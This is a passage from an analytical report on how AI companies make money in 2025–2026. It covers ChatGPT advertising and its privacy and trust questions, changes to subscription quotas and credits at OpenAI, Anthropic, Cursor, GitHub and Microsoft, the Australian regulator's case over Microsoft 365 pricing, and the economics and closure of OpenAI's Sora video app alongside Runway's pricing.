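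Ads still bring in a small share of OpenAI's revenue. Two billion dollars is about 4% of the $50 billion run rate that Forlini gives for the whole company at the end of November. Ads have also earned less than OpenAI had hoped. In April it expected to make $2.5 billion from them in 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*. Even if ads had earned at the August rate from March to August and at the Cyber Monday rate from September to December, they would have brought in only $1.5 billion.

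Further growth depends on whether the ads work for the companies that buy them. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that several days before the August announcement, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results. OpenAI replied with examples, such as an online shop that made $3 in sales for every dollar it spent on ads over 28 days. Examples chosen by OpenAI don't show how most advertisers do, and the shop's figure is for sales, not profit. But most campaigns now pay by the click or let OpenAI's system aim for a particular result, such as a purchase, so ads that don't work should soon reduce OpenAI's revenue.

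### Trust and privacy

People ask chatbots for advice, and a company that sells ads in its chatbot has a reason to bias that advice towards advertisers. In December 2025, before the ads began, reports emerged that OpenAI's models might favour sponsored content in their answers, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, replied in January that "ads will not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The company labels its ads and keeps them separate from the answers.

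This promise is hard to check from outside. A user can see that an ad is separate, but not whether the answer would have recommended a different product if nobody had been advertising. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them, but it published neither the measures nor the numbers. The dismissal rate would also be low if people ignored the ads.

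A company that earns money from every question has a reason to keep people talking. In January, OpenAI addressed this by committing not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and to put trust ahead of revenue. Free users still had a message limit then, which restricted how far the company could act on that incentive. Since the limit ended in August, users have had to rely more on OpenAI's commitment.

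Advertising in a chatbot raises privacy questions about who uses the conversations and for what. OpenAI says that advertisers never see chats, chat histories or personal details, only totals such as the number of views and clicks, and that it never sells users' data to them. Users can turn off personalised ads, delete their ad data, and stop the company from using past chats to choose ads. But OpenAI itself uses the conversation to choose the ad. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a planned divorce and later sees an ad for a law firm may object even though the firm never saw the chat.

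Clicking on an ad can also reveal what someone has asked a chatbot. If a company advertises only to people who ask about debt, anyone who arrives through the ad has probably asked about debt. In February OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting. By August it was offering advertisers "custom audiences", which on other advertising platforms usually means lists of specific people the advertiser wants to reach. It was also offering a tracking pixel, a piece of code on the advertiser's website that shows what visitors do after they click. Both tools are common in online advertising, but people tell chatbots things they wouldn't type into a shop's search box.

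### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, which has pledged to keep Claude free of ads, bought Super Bowl commercials in February 2026 attacking OpenAI's decision to run ads, according to a Reuters report that Zhang and colleagues cite.

Anthropic's pledge not to run ads in Claude costs it less than the same pledge would cost OpenAI. Almost four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, mostly businesses, and Claude has far fewer free users than ChatGPT. Ads would add little revenue, and they might worry companies whose staff put confidential work into Claude. The pledge would be harder to keep if Claude became as popular as ChatGPT. Serving a billion free users at ChatGPT's 2025 cost per user would require roughly $5 billion to $6.5 billion a year, which paying customers would have to cover.

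Google, like OpenAI, has put ads into its generative AI products, but Google already had ad revenue to lose, and OpenAI did not. Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear in its search results, and ads already pay for the search engine. When a summary answers the question, people have less reason to click on anything else, including the ads, so Google needs ads around its AI answers partly to protect its existing revenue. Google can also use its search profits to pay for free use of its Gemini assistant, so it can afford to wait longer than OpenAI for its assistant to cover its costs.

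In the model of Zhang and colleagues, an ad-free rival like Claude should push OpenAI to show fewer ads. OpenAI has instead expanded its ads from one country to more than 40, and ChatGPT's user numbers have kept growing. The ads may still have kept some people away, since the end of the message limits must also have attracted users. But any loss has been small enough for free unlimited chat to outweigh it.

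## How paid plans change after launch: quotas, credits and new tiers

ChatGPT shows ads only on its two cheapest plans, so fees on the other plans have to cover the cost of serving their subscribers. The best-known subscription, ChatGPT Plus, cost $20 a month when OpenAI announced it in February 2023 and still cost $20 in October 2026. Companies have instead changed how much use a plan includes and how they measure that use, and have added cheaper and more expensive plans.

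### List prices since 2023

The table compares US monthly prices for individuals. Prices after launch are from October 2026 for ChatGPT and January 2026 for the other assistants, whose makers may have changed them since.

| Assistant | First paid plan | Same plan later | Added below it | Added above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Plus, $20, February 2023 | $20 | Go, $8 | Pro, $100, $200 or $500 |
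| Claude | Pro, $20, September 2023 | $20 | None | Max, $100 or $200 |
| Gemini | Google One AI Premium, $19.99, February 2024 | $19.99, renamed Google AI Pro | Google AI Plus, $7.99 | Google AI Ultra, $249.99 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Copilot Pro, $20, January 2024 | $19.99, replaced by Microsoft 365 Premium | Microsoft 365 Personal with Copilot, $9.99 | None |
| GitHub Copilot (programming) | Individual, $10, June 2022 | $10, renamed Pro | Free version | Pro+, $39 |
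| Cursor (programming) | Pro, $20, 2023 | $20 | None | Pro+, $60, and Ultra, $200 |

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all priced their plans within a cent of OpenAI's $20 at launch. Because the four plans are similar, any company that charged more would stand out. Since then, inflation has slightly reduced the real price of a $20 plan.

The more expensive plans mostly offer more of the same service. Anthropic advertised its two Max plans as five and twenty times the use of Claude Pro. For a subscriber who uses the whole allowance, the $100 plan costs as much per unit of use as the $20 Pro plan, and the $200 plan costs half as much.

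Plans cheaper than a company's original paid plan offer weaker models or less use. ChatGPT Go has only the small model that free users get, while Google AI Plus includes Google's better models but allows less use of them than AI Pro does.

### What the fee buys

A plan's *list price* is its published monthly fee, and its *effective price* is what the subscriber pays for each use. Suppose a $20 plan includes 1,000 messages a month. Someone who sends all of them pays 2 cents a message. If the company cuts the quota to 600 and keeps the fee, that person's effective price rises by two-thirds, to 3.3 cents a message.

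Cutting the quota to 600 messages affects only people who send more than that. Someone who sends 100 a month still pays 20 cents per message. Raising the fee to $33 instead would have cost the heavy user the same per message as the cut does, but the light user would have paid two-thirds more.

The messages have also improved, so a fair comparison has to allow for quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how fast prices fell for a given quality of model, using 21,024 published prices that developers pay for text and code models. An index that follows each model's price from month to month fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and the index misses the improvement when they release a better one at a similar price.

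Zhu gave each model a capability score based on its benchmark results and estimated that prices for the same score fell by about 40% a year. The plausible range is 29% to 59%, depending on how Zhu corrected for errors in the scores and whether the scale included six benchmarks that some models may have seen in training.

If the cost of a message of a given quality fell 40% a year, the fall would exactly cancel the quota cut in the example. The subscriber would pay 1.67 times as much for each message, but a message of the same quality would cost 0.6 times what it did a year earlier, and 1.67 × 0.6 = 1. A company could make the same cut every year without making heavy users pay more for the same quality.

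However, prices fell unevenly. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and Zhu found no decline between January and July 2026. A company that cut its quotas in that period could not cite falling prices for the same quality.

Better models may also use more tokens to do the same job. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, mainly because there was little data on tasks. Emberson and Roodman, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Their method tracks the cheapest way to do a task at each moment, so it is a better guide for developers who can switch models every month than for subscribers who use whatever their plan provides.

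### Why a flat fee stops covering its costs

Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month, which brings in $2,000. Ninety of them cost the company $4 each and ten cost $150 each, so the company spends $1,860 and has $140 left. If five of the light users become heavy users, the company loses $590 a month.

| 100 subscribers | Revenue | Cost of serving them | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 heavy users, no cap | $2,000 | $1,860 | $140 |
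| 15 heavy users, no cap | $2,000 | $2,590 | −$590 |
| 15 heavy users, each capped at $60 of cost | $2,000 | $1,240 | $760 |
| 15 heavy users on a $100 plan, no cap | $3,200 | $2,590 | $610 |

Capping heavy use makes the plan profitable again without affecting the 85 light users. Selling the heavy users a $100 plan works almost as well and lets them use the tool as much as before, although each of them still costs the company $50 more than they pay.

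Raising everyone's fee works less well. The company would need $25.90 from each of the 100 subscribers to break even. Light users would then pay more than six times what they cost to serve, so they would have the most reason to leave. If 20 of them left, the company would need $31.40 from each of the remaining 80, which might drive out more light users.

The number of heavy users can jump without any change in price. When a company adds a programming agent that can work for hours on one instruction, some subscribers who used to cost the company $4 a month may start to cost it $150. The four companies below all changed their limits after their products began to support long tasks like these.

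### Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Cursor is a program for writing code with AI, made by the American company Anysphere. Anysphere pays much of its inference cost to the companies whose models Cursor uses, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor's $20 Pro plan used to include 500 fast requests a month, and a request counted the same whether the model corrected one line or reworked a whole project.

On 16 June 2025 Cursor switched from counting requests to an allowance based on what the models cost, and launched the $200 Ultra plan with 20 times the use of Pro. Two weeks later it published a clarification because subscribers were confused, according to Gupta's study of AI companies' pricing pages, *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026). Some had used up their allowance in a few requests or received unexpected charges. Cursor apologised for explaining the change badly and offered refunds. It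 defended the change, saying that newer models use more tokens on long tasks, so the hardest requests can cost ten times as much as simple ones.

Cursor estimated that the Pro plan would now cover about 225 typical requests on Claude Sonnet 4, 550 on Google's Gemini or 650 on GPT-4.1. For subscribers who had been using all 500 requests, the price per request therefore rose from 4 cents to about 9 cents on Sonnet 4 but fell to about 3 cents on GPT-4.1.

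GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, began charging for extra use of its Copilot programming assistant two days after Cursor's change. Its $10 plan included unlimited use of a standard model and 300 *premium requests* a month for stronger models. Additional premium requests cost 4 cents each.

Premium requests work like credits, because one question to some models uses up several. The $39 Pro+ plan included 1,500 requests, which works out to 2.6 cents each. A question to Claude Opus 4 used ten, so the plan covered 150 such questions at 26 cents each.

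Cursor and GitHub divided the risk of long tasks differently. A company that counts requests bears the extra cost when a request turns into an hour of work, whereas counting tokens or their cost shifts it to the subscriber, who can't easily tell beforehand how much of the allowance a task will use. A request quota is easier for subscribers to plan around, but it is expensive to offer once people use the tool for long tasks.

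### Claude's weekly limits

On 28 July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly usage limits for Claude's Pro and Max plans, on top of its existing limit on use in any five hours. The weekly limits took effect a month later. Anthropic expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, mainly heavy users of Claude Code, its programming agent.

A limit that resets every five hours does little to restrain a program that runs all the time. A person who works eight hours a day for five days might use about ten of these periods in a week, but an agent running day and night can use 33. Anthropic cited this continuous use as a reason for the change, along with account sharing and reselling. It also described one subscriber on a $200 plan who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model. Anthropic probably calculated that figure from its developer prices, so its own cost would have been lower.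 But even a cost of $10,000 would have equaled the fees of 50 subscribers on that plan.

The weekly limits also changed what the larger plans were worth. Anthropic estimated that a Pro subscriber could use Claude Code with its Sonnet 4 model for 40 to 80 hours a week, and a subscriber to the $200 Max plan for 240 to 480 hours. Anthropic had advertised this Max plan as twenty times Pro, but it now gave six times the Sonnet hours for ten times the price, so each hour cost more than on Pro. The plan still allowed twenty times Pro's usage within each five-hour period, and it also included 24 to 40 hours a week of the stronger Opus 4.

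Max subscribers who reached the weekly limit could buy more use at the prices developers pay. Like GitHub's customers, they paid a flat fee for ordinary use and a metered charge for anything beyond it.

### OpenAI's limits in autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI planned to lower the usage limits on Work, its tool for long tasks, and Codex, its programming tool, in the $200 Pro plan. After subscribers objected, OpenAI dropped the cut and doubled the limits on all its Pro plans, according to the Free Press Journal. The reversal fits other evidence suggesting that switching costs are modest, since a company whose customers could not easily leave could have gone ahead with the cut.

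OpenAI's next change covered more people. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, explains that chat had one allowance while Work and Codex shared another. A subscriber who had used up the Codex allowance building an app could still discuss the code with a reasoning model in ordinary chat. According to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, a single allowance replaces the two for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, starting in December. OpenAI also now counts tokens instead of messages. Chats with the fast Instant model don't count toward the limit, so subscribers who reach it can keep using that model. They can also wait, upgrade or buy credits.

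Merging two allowances doesn't by itself make anyone worse off. Suppose Codex and chat each had an allowance of 100 units, and the merged allowance is 200. A subscriber who used all 100 Codex units but only 20 chat units could now use the other 80 on Codex. The company's costs would rise, however, because subscribers could use units they previously left unused, so it has a reason to make the merged allowance smaller than the old two combined.

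OpenAI has not published the size of the new allowance. It expects that most subscribers won't run out more often, but a spokesperson told TechCrunch that a small number of heavy users may reach their limits sooner. This suggests either that the combined allowance is smaller than the two it replaces, or that heavy users get less usage when OpenAI counts tokens instead of messages. Some subscribers feared they would get less of the advanced reasoning models for the same fee. The news site Decrypt asked OpenAI whether this was true but had received no answer by publication. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, an opinion piece from early November, had already predicted that many paying customers would dislike the trade.

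OpenAI presented the merger as a simplification that lets people move between conversation and complex tasks in one place. Cost is a likely second reason, because a message quota no longer limits what a subscriber costs if a chat can turn into a long task by itself. Anthropic had already combined Claude's chat with its Cowork agent, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI承认GPT-6.2计费出错* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes.

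In late November, while a small group of Pro subscribers was trying the combined allowance, OpenAI admitted that it had been undercounting use of its new GPT-6.2 models since their launch. *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) quotes the company as saying that, after the correction, "the same work will use more of your plan's usage allowance". Subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on the larger Astra model and 25% faster on Sol.

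If "40% faster" means each task uses 1.4 times as much of the allowance, the allowance covers about 71% of the work it did in the launch week, and the effective price is 40% higher. If it means the allowance lasts 40% less time, it covers 60% of the work, and the effective price is 67% higher. On Sol, the effective price rises by 25% or 33% under the same two readings.

This was a price rise only compared with the mistaken discount. According to 凤凰网, an allowance still covered more use on the new models than on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not charge anyone for the difference afterwards and gave Go, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers one extra limit reset as an apology.

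Subscribers experienced the two changes together. On 1 December, TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported that the shared allowance was in force and people were complaining about how quickly it ran out. At that rate, the subscriber in the headline would have used up a five-hour allowance in 28 minutes, though one person's post doesn't show how common this was. AiSeek's *OpenAI combines Chat and Work limits for a small group* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, cites an estimate from Decrypt that a Plus subscriber may get as few as five Astra messages in five hours when using Work or Codex.

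Subscribers complained partly because they could see how much of their allowance remained but had no clear way to tell how much a given task would use. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of the allowance in tokens or how much a task typically uses, so neither subscribers nor people comparing the plan with Claude Pro can calculate the effective price of Plus.

### Microsoft 365 and the cheaper plan

Microsoft raised the price of Microsoft 365, its subscription to Word, Excel and other office programs, when it added Copilot to the Personal and Family plans in Australia on 31 October 2024. GadgetGuy's *ACCC takes Microsoft to court over pricier Copilot 365 plans* gives the annual price of the Personal plan as A$109 before the change and A$159 after, a rise of 46%. The Family plan went from A$139 to A$179. In the United States, the Personal plan rose from $6.99 to $9.99 a month in January 2025.

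Adding Copilot to an existing subscription brings in money from people who would never have bought it separately. It costs A$50 a year, or about A$4 a month, much less than a $20 chatbot subscription. Microsoft can charge so little partly because many of these subscribers will hardly use it. The plans also cap Copilot use, which protects Microsoft from the heavy users in the earlier example.

Subscribers who didn't want Copilot could keep their old plan at the old price, under the name "Classic". The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) alleges that Microsoft hid this option. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. The Nightly's *ACCC sues Microsoft Australia* says it did so in two emails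 and a blog post. Microsoft offered the Classic plan only to people who started to cancel.

Australia's regulator sued Microsoft in the Federal Court on 27 October 2025, seeking penalties, compensation for customers and its costs, according to Reuters' *Australia sues Microsoft over AI-linked subscription price hikes* (2025). The case is about what Microsoft told customers, because Australian law lets a company raise its prices and add a product to a plan but forbids it to mislead people about their choices.

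ACCC chair Gina Cass-Gottlieb said that Microsoft "deliberately omitted reference to the Classic plans" to move more people onto the more expensive ones, according to Information Age's *Microsoft 365 price hikes misled Australians, ACCC says*. She argued that many people would not cancel because they depend on the programs. Subscriptions renewed automatically, so anyone who did nothing moved to the higher price, which made the alleged omission more valuable to Microsoft.

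The maximum penalty for each breach is at least A$50 million, and can instead be three times what the company gained. If all 2.7 million subscribers had paid an extra A$50 for one year, Microsoft would have received A$135 million, and three times that is A$405 million. The real gain was probably smaller, because family subscribers paid only A$40 more and some people would have chosen Copilot if they had known about both options.

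Microsoft first said it was reviewing the claim, according to iTnews' *ACCC accuses Microsoft of misleading 2.7 million Australians over M365 fees*. In November 2025 it apologised to subscribers in Australia and New Zealand for not being clearer, and offered to refund the difference to those who switched to the Classic plan. No judgment or settlement appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the ACCC's claims remain allegations.

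New Zealand's Commerce Commission chose not to investigate a complaint by the consumer group Consumer NZ about the same conduct. In July 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into whether Microsoft had obscured the cheaper plan there too (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*).

Microsoft also moved Copilot from a separate purchase into its main business subscription. In July 2023 it announced Copilot as an extra $30 a month per employee. In September 2026 it listed business plans with Copilot built in at $18 to $32 a month per employee, according to Gupta.

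### How AI companies charged in September 2026

Individual cases may be unusual, but a count across many companies can help show what is typical. Gupta, who works for the payments company Stripe but did the research independently, coded the published prices of 75 AI offerings in mid-September 2026. Fifty-two came from the fifty companies on Forbes's list of leading AI firms, with OpenAI and Anthropic each counted twice because they sell to developers and to consumers. Another 14 were cloud platforms, and Gupta picked the last nine for their distinctive pricing.

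Of the 52 products from the Forbes list, 23 had no public price. The other 29 divided as follows:

| Main way of charging | Products |
|---|---|
| Subscription with a quota | 16 |
| Payment for each unit of use | 7 |
| Credits bought in advance | 2 |
| Fee per employee, plus charges for extra use | 2 |
| Flat fee per employee | 1 |
| Payment per result | 1 |

Most of these companies' products with public prices (55%) are subscriptions with quotas. Some products fit more than one category. A second person classified 11 of the products with public prices and agreed with the first on eight. Gupta tried every defensible way of classifying the doubtful cases, and subscriptions with quotas were always the largest group, at between 41% and 65% of products.

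Gupta could also identify the cheapest way to start for 44 of the 75 offerings. Of those, 25 (57%) let people start free, 13 charged by use from the beginning, five required a subscription of $8 to $20 a month and one charged 99 cents for each customer query it resolved. Free entry is common, but Gupta counted free tiers, free trials and starter credits together, so the 57% doesn't show how many companies let people keep using their tools for free.

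A company that sells a quota in credits can raise the effective price by making a popular model use more credits per request, as Gupta notes, while the fee and the number of credits stay the same. Consumer services for video, images and music mostly charge in credits. Buyers often lack the information to notice such a change. Of the 19 products in the whole study that had a subscription with a quota, ten, including ChatGPT and Claude, had pricing pages that did not explain how the quota worked.

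These counts cover one week in September 2026 and can't show whether quotas have become more common. Gupta also checked archived copies of 39 companies' pricing pages from mid-2023, mid-2024 and mid-2025. But the number of pages with readable prices grew from nine in 2023 to 27 in 2026, so the percentages could have changed because different companies were in the sample. All 39 companies were also prominent in 2026. Any that tried another way of charging and failed would be missing, which would make the survivors' methods look more successful than they were.

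Gupta's list of dated price changes has a similar weakness, because it includes only changes that companies announced publicly. It contains five in 2023, four in 2024, five in 2025 and two in the first four months of 2026. Only seven companies had readable prices at all four dates. Six charged the same way throughout, and the seventh, the presentation maker Gamma, moved from a flat fee to a quota between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

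## Video generation: free launches, credits and the closure of Sora

Video is much more expensive to give away than text. OpenAI still offered video generation free in a separate app, Sora, for six months before announcing that it would close the service. Runway, an American company that also makes video models, gives new users enough credits for a few seconds of video and charges for any more.

### Why a clip takes so much computing

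A language model writes a short answer as a few hundred tokens, one after another. Most video models instead start with random noise covering the whole clip and remove it over many passes, processing the frames together so that a face or a car looks the same from one moment to the next.

Ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, which the model compresses into blocks. Suppose each block covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. A clip of 1,280 by 720 pixels then contains 216,000 blocks, and a model that makes 50 passes over them processes almost 11 million. The model also compares blocks with one another, so doubling a clip's length can more than double the work.

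At OpenAI's developer prices, ten seconds of video from its Sora 2 model cost $1, as much as about 300 short messages on the small Luna model.

### Sora's free app

OpenAI first offered Sora as part of its subscriptions. In December 2024, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here*, ChatGPT Plus subscribers could make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month at no extra cost, and Pro subscribers got ten times as much use.

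At the end of September 2025 OpenAI released a free Sora app built on Sora 2. Users typed a description, received a ten-second clip a few minutes later and could share it in a feed like TikTok's. They could also put their own faces in the videos. The company admitted only invited iPhone users in the United States and Canada at first, but people downloaded the app a million times in under five days, according to BGR's *Sora Reaches 1M Downloads On iPhone Faster Than ChatGPT* (2025).

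Each user could make 30 free clips a day, which would have cost $30 at the developer price, or $900 a month. On 30 October, OpenAI began selling ten extra clips for $4, according to Engadget's *OpenAI now sells extra Sora credits for $4* (2025). Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, wrote that the team had been amazed by how much the heaviest users wanted to make and that the economics were "completely unsustainable". The extra clips can't have helped much, because at 40 cents each they sold for less than half of what developers paid for the same length of video.

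Peebles also warned that OpenAI would run out of chips unless the free allowance shrank. On 28 November he cut it to six clips a day, as TechRadar's *OpenAI and Google quietly limit free Sora, Nano Banana Pro* (2025) reported, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept their old limits. Even six clips a day come to $180 a month per user at the developer price. If a new subscriber is worth $240, three-quarters of the users who made that many clips would have to subscribe every month for OpenAI to break even under the formula.

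| Month | Downloads | Events |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.5 million | The app opens with 30 free clips a day |
| October 2025 | 2.5 million | Extra clips go on sale |
| November 2025 | 3.2 million | The free allowance falls to six clips a day |
| December 2025 | 2.2 million | OpenAI and Disney announce a licensing deal |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million | In-app spending falls by about a third |
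| February 2026 | 1.1 million | Disney says Sora clips will soon appear on Disney+ |

These download figures are estimates by the app analytics firm Appfigures. Those up to January come from Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* (2026), and February's comes from iAfrica.

Many people who downloaded Sora soon stopped using it. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, cites data from the web analytics firm Similarweb showing that users peaked at about a million soon after the launch and later fell below 500,000. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* describes these as daily users. Downloads kept rising until November, so people were abandoning Sora while millions of others were trying it. By the end of January the app had about 9.6 million downloads, roughly 19 for each person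 who still used it on a given day.

The smaller allowance may have made the decline worse, since downloads fell 32% in the month after the cut. It can't have started the decline, because user numbers peaked while the limit was still 30.

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that Disney would license more than 200 characters for Sora videos and invest $1 billion in the company. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. Many Disney executives learned of the decision less than an hour before the announcement, according to Jin and Toonkel. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that the investment never happened and that no money had changed hands.

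According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026), the Sora app and website closed on 26 April, and developers' access was to end on 24 September. Users could spend leftover credits on Codex. iAfrica reported that subscribers could still use Sora 2 in ChatGPT, but Axios reported in *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* that OpenAI had ruled out video generation there.

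### What Sora cost OpenAI

Two estimates of Sora's daily cost are in circulation, and one is about fifteen times the other.

The higher estimate multiplies an analyst's figure of $1.30 a clip by 11.3 million clips a day, which comes to about $15 million a day. The cost per clip is believable, since OpenAI charged developers $1 a clip, but the number of clips is much harder to believe. If a million people used Sora on its busiest days, each would have had to make 11 clips a day. After the November cut, 500,000 people using their whole free allowance could have made only 3 million clips a day, at a cost of $3.9 million.

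The lower estimate, a loss of about $1 million a day, comes from Jin and Toonkel, who cite one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Other outlets, including The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, took the figure from the Journal, so their reports don't confirm it independently. The figure does fit the number of users, since $1 million pays for about 770,000 clips at $1.30 each, or one and a half a day for each of 500,000 people. The loss may also include staff and the training of new models, in which case people were making fewer clips.

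The app's sales barely reduced the loss. In-app spending peaked at $540,000 in December, or about $17,000 a day, and fell to $367,000 in January, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI's Sora app hits a wall after early success* (2026). The app took in an estimated $2.1 million over its lifetime, enough to cover about two days of losses. If all of that came from the $4 packs, OpenAI sold 5.25 million extra clips, which would have cost $6.8 million to make at $1.30 each.

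That total leaves out subscriptions, which *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* describes as the source of most of Sora's revenue. Plus subscribers could make a limited number of 15-second clips, and Pro subscribers could make 25-second clips with a stronger model. Their fees also paid for the rest of ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how much Sora earned. But to cover another $1 million a day, OpenAI would have needed the entire fees of 1.5 million more Plus subscribers, three times the number of people using Sora on a typical day near the end.

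### Why OpenAI closed it

In a statement to CBS News, OpenAI cited growing demand for computing and a need to focus as its reasons for closing Sora (*OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*). Reporters have added several other explanations, not all equally well supported.

Sora's reported loss alone is a weak reason for closing it. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, or about $93 million a day, so that loss was about 1% of its spending. Disney's $1 billion would have covered the loss for almost three years. OpenAI could also have ended free use and kept selling video to subscribers and developers.

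A shortage of chips explains more, because a chip making a free clip can't serve a paying customer at the same time. According to Jin and Toonkel, OpenAI was weeks away from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and needed computing power for the programming and business products that would run on it. Peebles had blamed the same shortage for Sora's limits months earlier, when the app was near its peak, so OpenAI didn't invent this reason to justify the closure.

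Staying in the market would have required still more chips. OpenAI's researchers were about to train a new video model for ChatGPT when the company worked out the cost and cancelled it. Sora 2 Pro, its best video model, ranked only 19th on a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) argues that ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou had taken the lead, and that each could train on new uploads to its own large video platform. OpenAI had no such platform, and people weren't using the Sora app enough for it to become one.

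Weak retention is not a simple explanation for Sora's closure, because an app with fewer users needs fewer chips and costs less to run. But the loss of users also made Sora less worth keeping. OpenAI had hoped that the app would become a social network, which might have earned money from advertising, as ChatGPT was starting to do.

OpenAI's turn to business customers determined where its chips would go. A week before the announcement, OpenAI's Fidji Simo told staff that the company was pausing its "side quests" to concentrate on programming and business users, according to Axios. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in that market. OpenAI was also testing a business version of Sora, which Disney expected to use for marketing and special effects as early as the spring. OpenAI gave that up too, choosing programming and office tools over video even for wealthy customers.

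Sora also carried legal risks that OpenAI would want to reduce before selling shares to the public. Users had made videos of copyrighted characters and of dead celebrities, including Martin Luther King Jr. and Robin Williams, whose daughters asked people to stop. But OpenAI had already removed King's likeness, and the Disney deal would have solved part of the copyright problem and brought in customers. The legal risks probably made the decision to close Sora easier without causing it.

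The chip shortage therefore best explains the timing of the closure, and weak retention best explains why OpenAI closed Sora rather than another product. ChatGPT's free users also needed chips, but there were hundreds of millions of them and OpenAI had begun showing them ads.

### What Runway charges

Runway charges for video in credits. The table shows its prices in late November 2026, according to Runway's *Choose the Right Plan for You*. The last two columns assume that the subscriber spends all their credits on Gen-4.5, a Runway model that uses 12 credits for each second of video, or 120 for a ten-second clip.

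| Plan | Monthly price | Credits | Video included | Cost of ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 125, once only | About 10 seconds at the same rate | $0 |
| Standard | $15 | 625 a month | 52 seconds | $2.88 |
| Pro | $35 | 2,250 a month | 187 seconds | $1.87 |
| Max | $95 | 9,500 a month | 791 seconds | $1.20 |

On Runway's Standard plan, a credit costs 2.4 cents ($15 ÷ 625). A ten-second clip uses 120 credits, so it costs $2.88, or $2.30 if the subscriber pays for a year in advance. The monthly credits cover five such clips, with 25 left over. Runway advertises credit rollover only on its Max plan, so a Standard subscriber who can't use the last 25 pays $3 a clip. OpenAI sold extra Sora clips of the same length for 40 cents each.

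Runway calls its free plan "free forever", but users receive the 125 credits only once. The account stays open, but free video generation works like a trial that ends when the credits run out. The ten seconds in the table are hypothetical because, as of May, the free plan offered only the older Gen-4 Turbo model, according to *Accounts & Plans* (2026), a university course's guide to Runway. In June, Runway said the free credits covered 25 seconds of video from that model.

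A one-time grant of credits limits how much a free user can cost. Runway's *API Pricing & Costs* lists credits at one cent each for developers, so the 125 free credits are worth $1.25. At the earlier example's value of $240 per subscriber, Runway would break even if about one in 190 new users eventually subscribed. Sora's free users, by contrast, could receive more than $1.25 worth of video every day.

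Runway also sells access to other companies' models, which can use up credits much faster than its own. The costs below are scaled to ten seconds of video, although some models make clips of only four or five seconds. Aleph 2.0 is Runway's own model, Kling 4.0 comes from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and Seedance 2.0 Pro comes from ByteDance, which created TikTok.

| Model | Credits for ten seconds | Standard | Pro | Max |
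|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-4 Turbo | 60 (50 on Max) | $1.44 | $0.93 | $0.50 |
| Gen-4.5 | 120 | $2.88 | $1.87 | $1.20 |
| Kling 4.0, 1080p | 236 | $5.66 | $3.67 | $2.36 |
| Aleph 2.0 | 280 | $6.72 | $4.36 | $2.80 |
| Seedance 2.0 Pro, 1080p | 400 | $9.60 | $6.22 | $4.00 |

The Kling price excludes Runway's 25% discount on that model, which was due to end on 30 November. A Standard subscriber who uses only Seedance 2.0 Pro gets three four-second clips for $15 a month.

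People often need several attempts to get a clip they like. If someone keeps one clip in three, a usable ten-second Gen-4.5 clip on Standard costs $8.64. In autumn 2026 Runway added a draft mode for another ByteDance model, Seedance 2.5. According to Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* (2026), the mode makes a quick low-resolution version that the user can improve later, which makes failed attempts cheaper.

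Gen-4 Turbo seems to have become more expensive for some subscribers while the monthly fee stayed the same. In June, 125 credits bought 25 seconds, or five credits a second. By late November, 625 credits on Standard bought 104 seconds, or six credits a second. If the June rate also applied to Standard subscribers, their price for ten seconds rose from $1.20 to $1.44. The Max rate still worked out at five credits a second, so Runway either raised the rate only for the cheaper plans or had not updated the Max figure.

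The storage included in each plan also seems to have shrunk. In May the course guide listed 100 gigabytes for Standard and 500 for Pro, and in November it listed 20 and 100. Few subscribers would notice this as quickly as a higher fee.

### The end of Runway's unlimited plan

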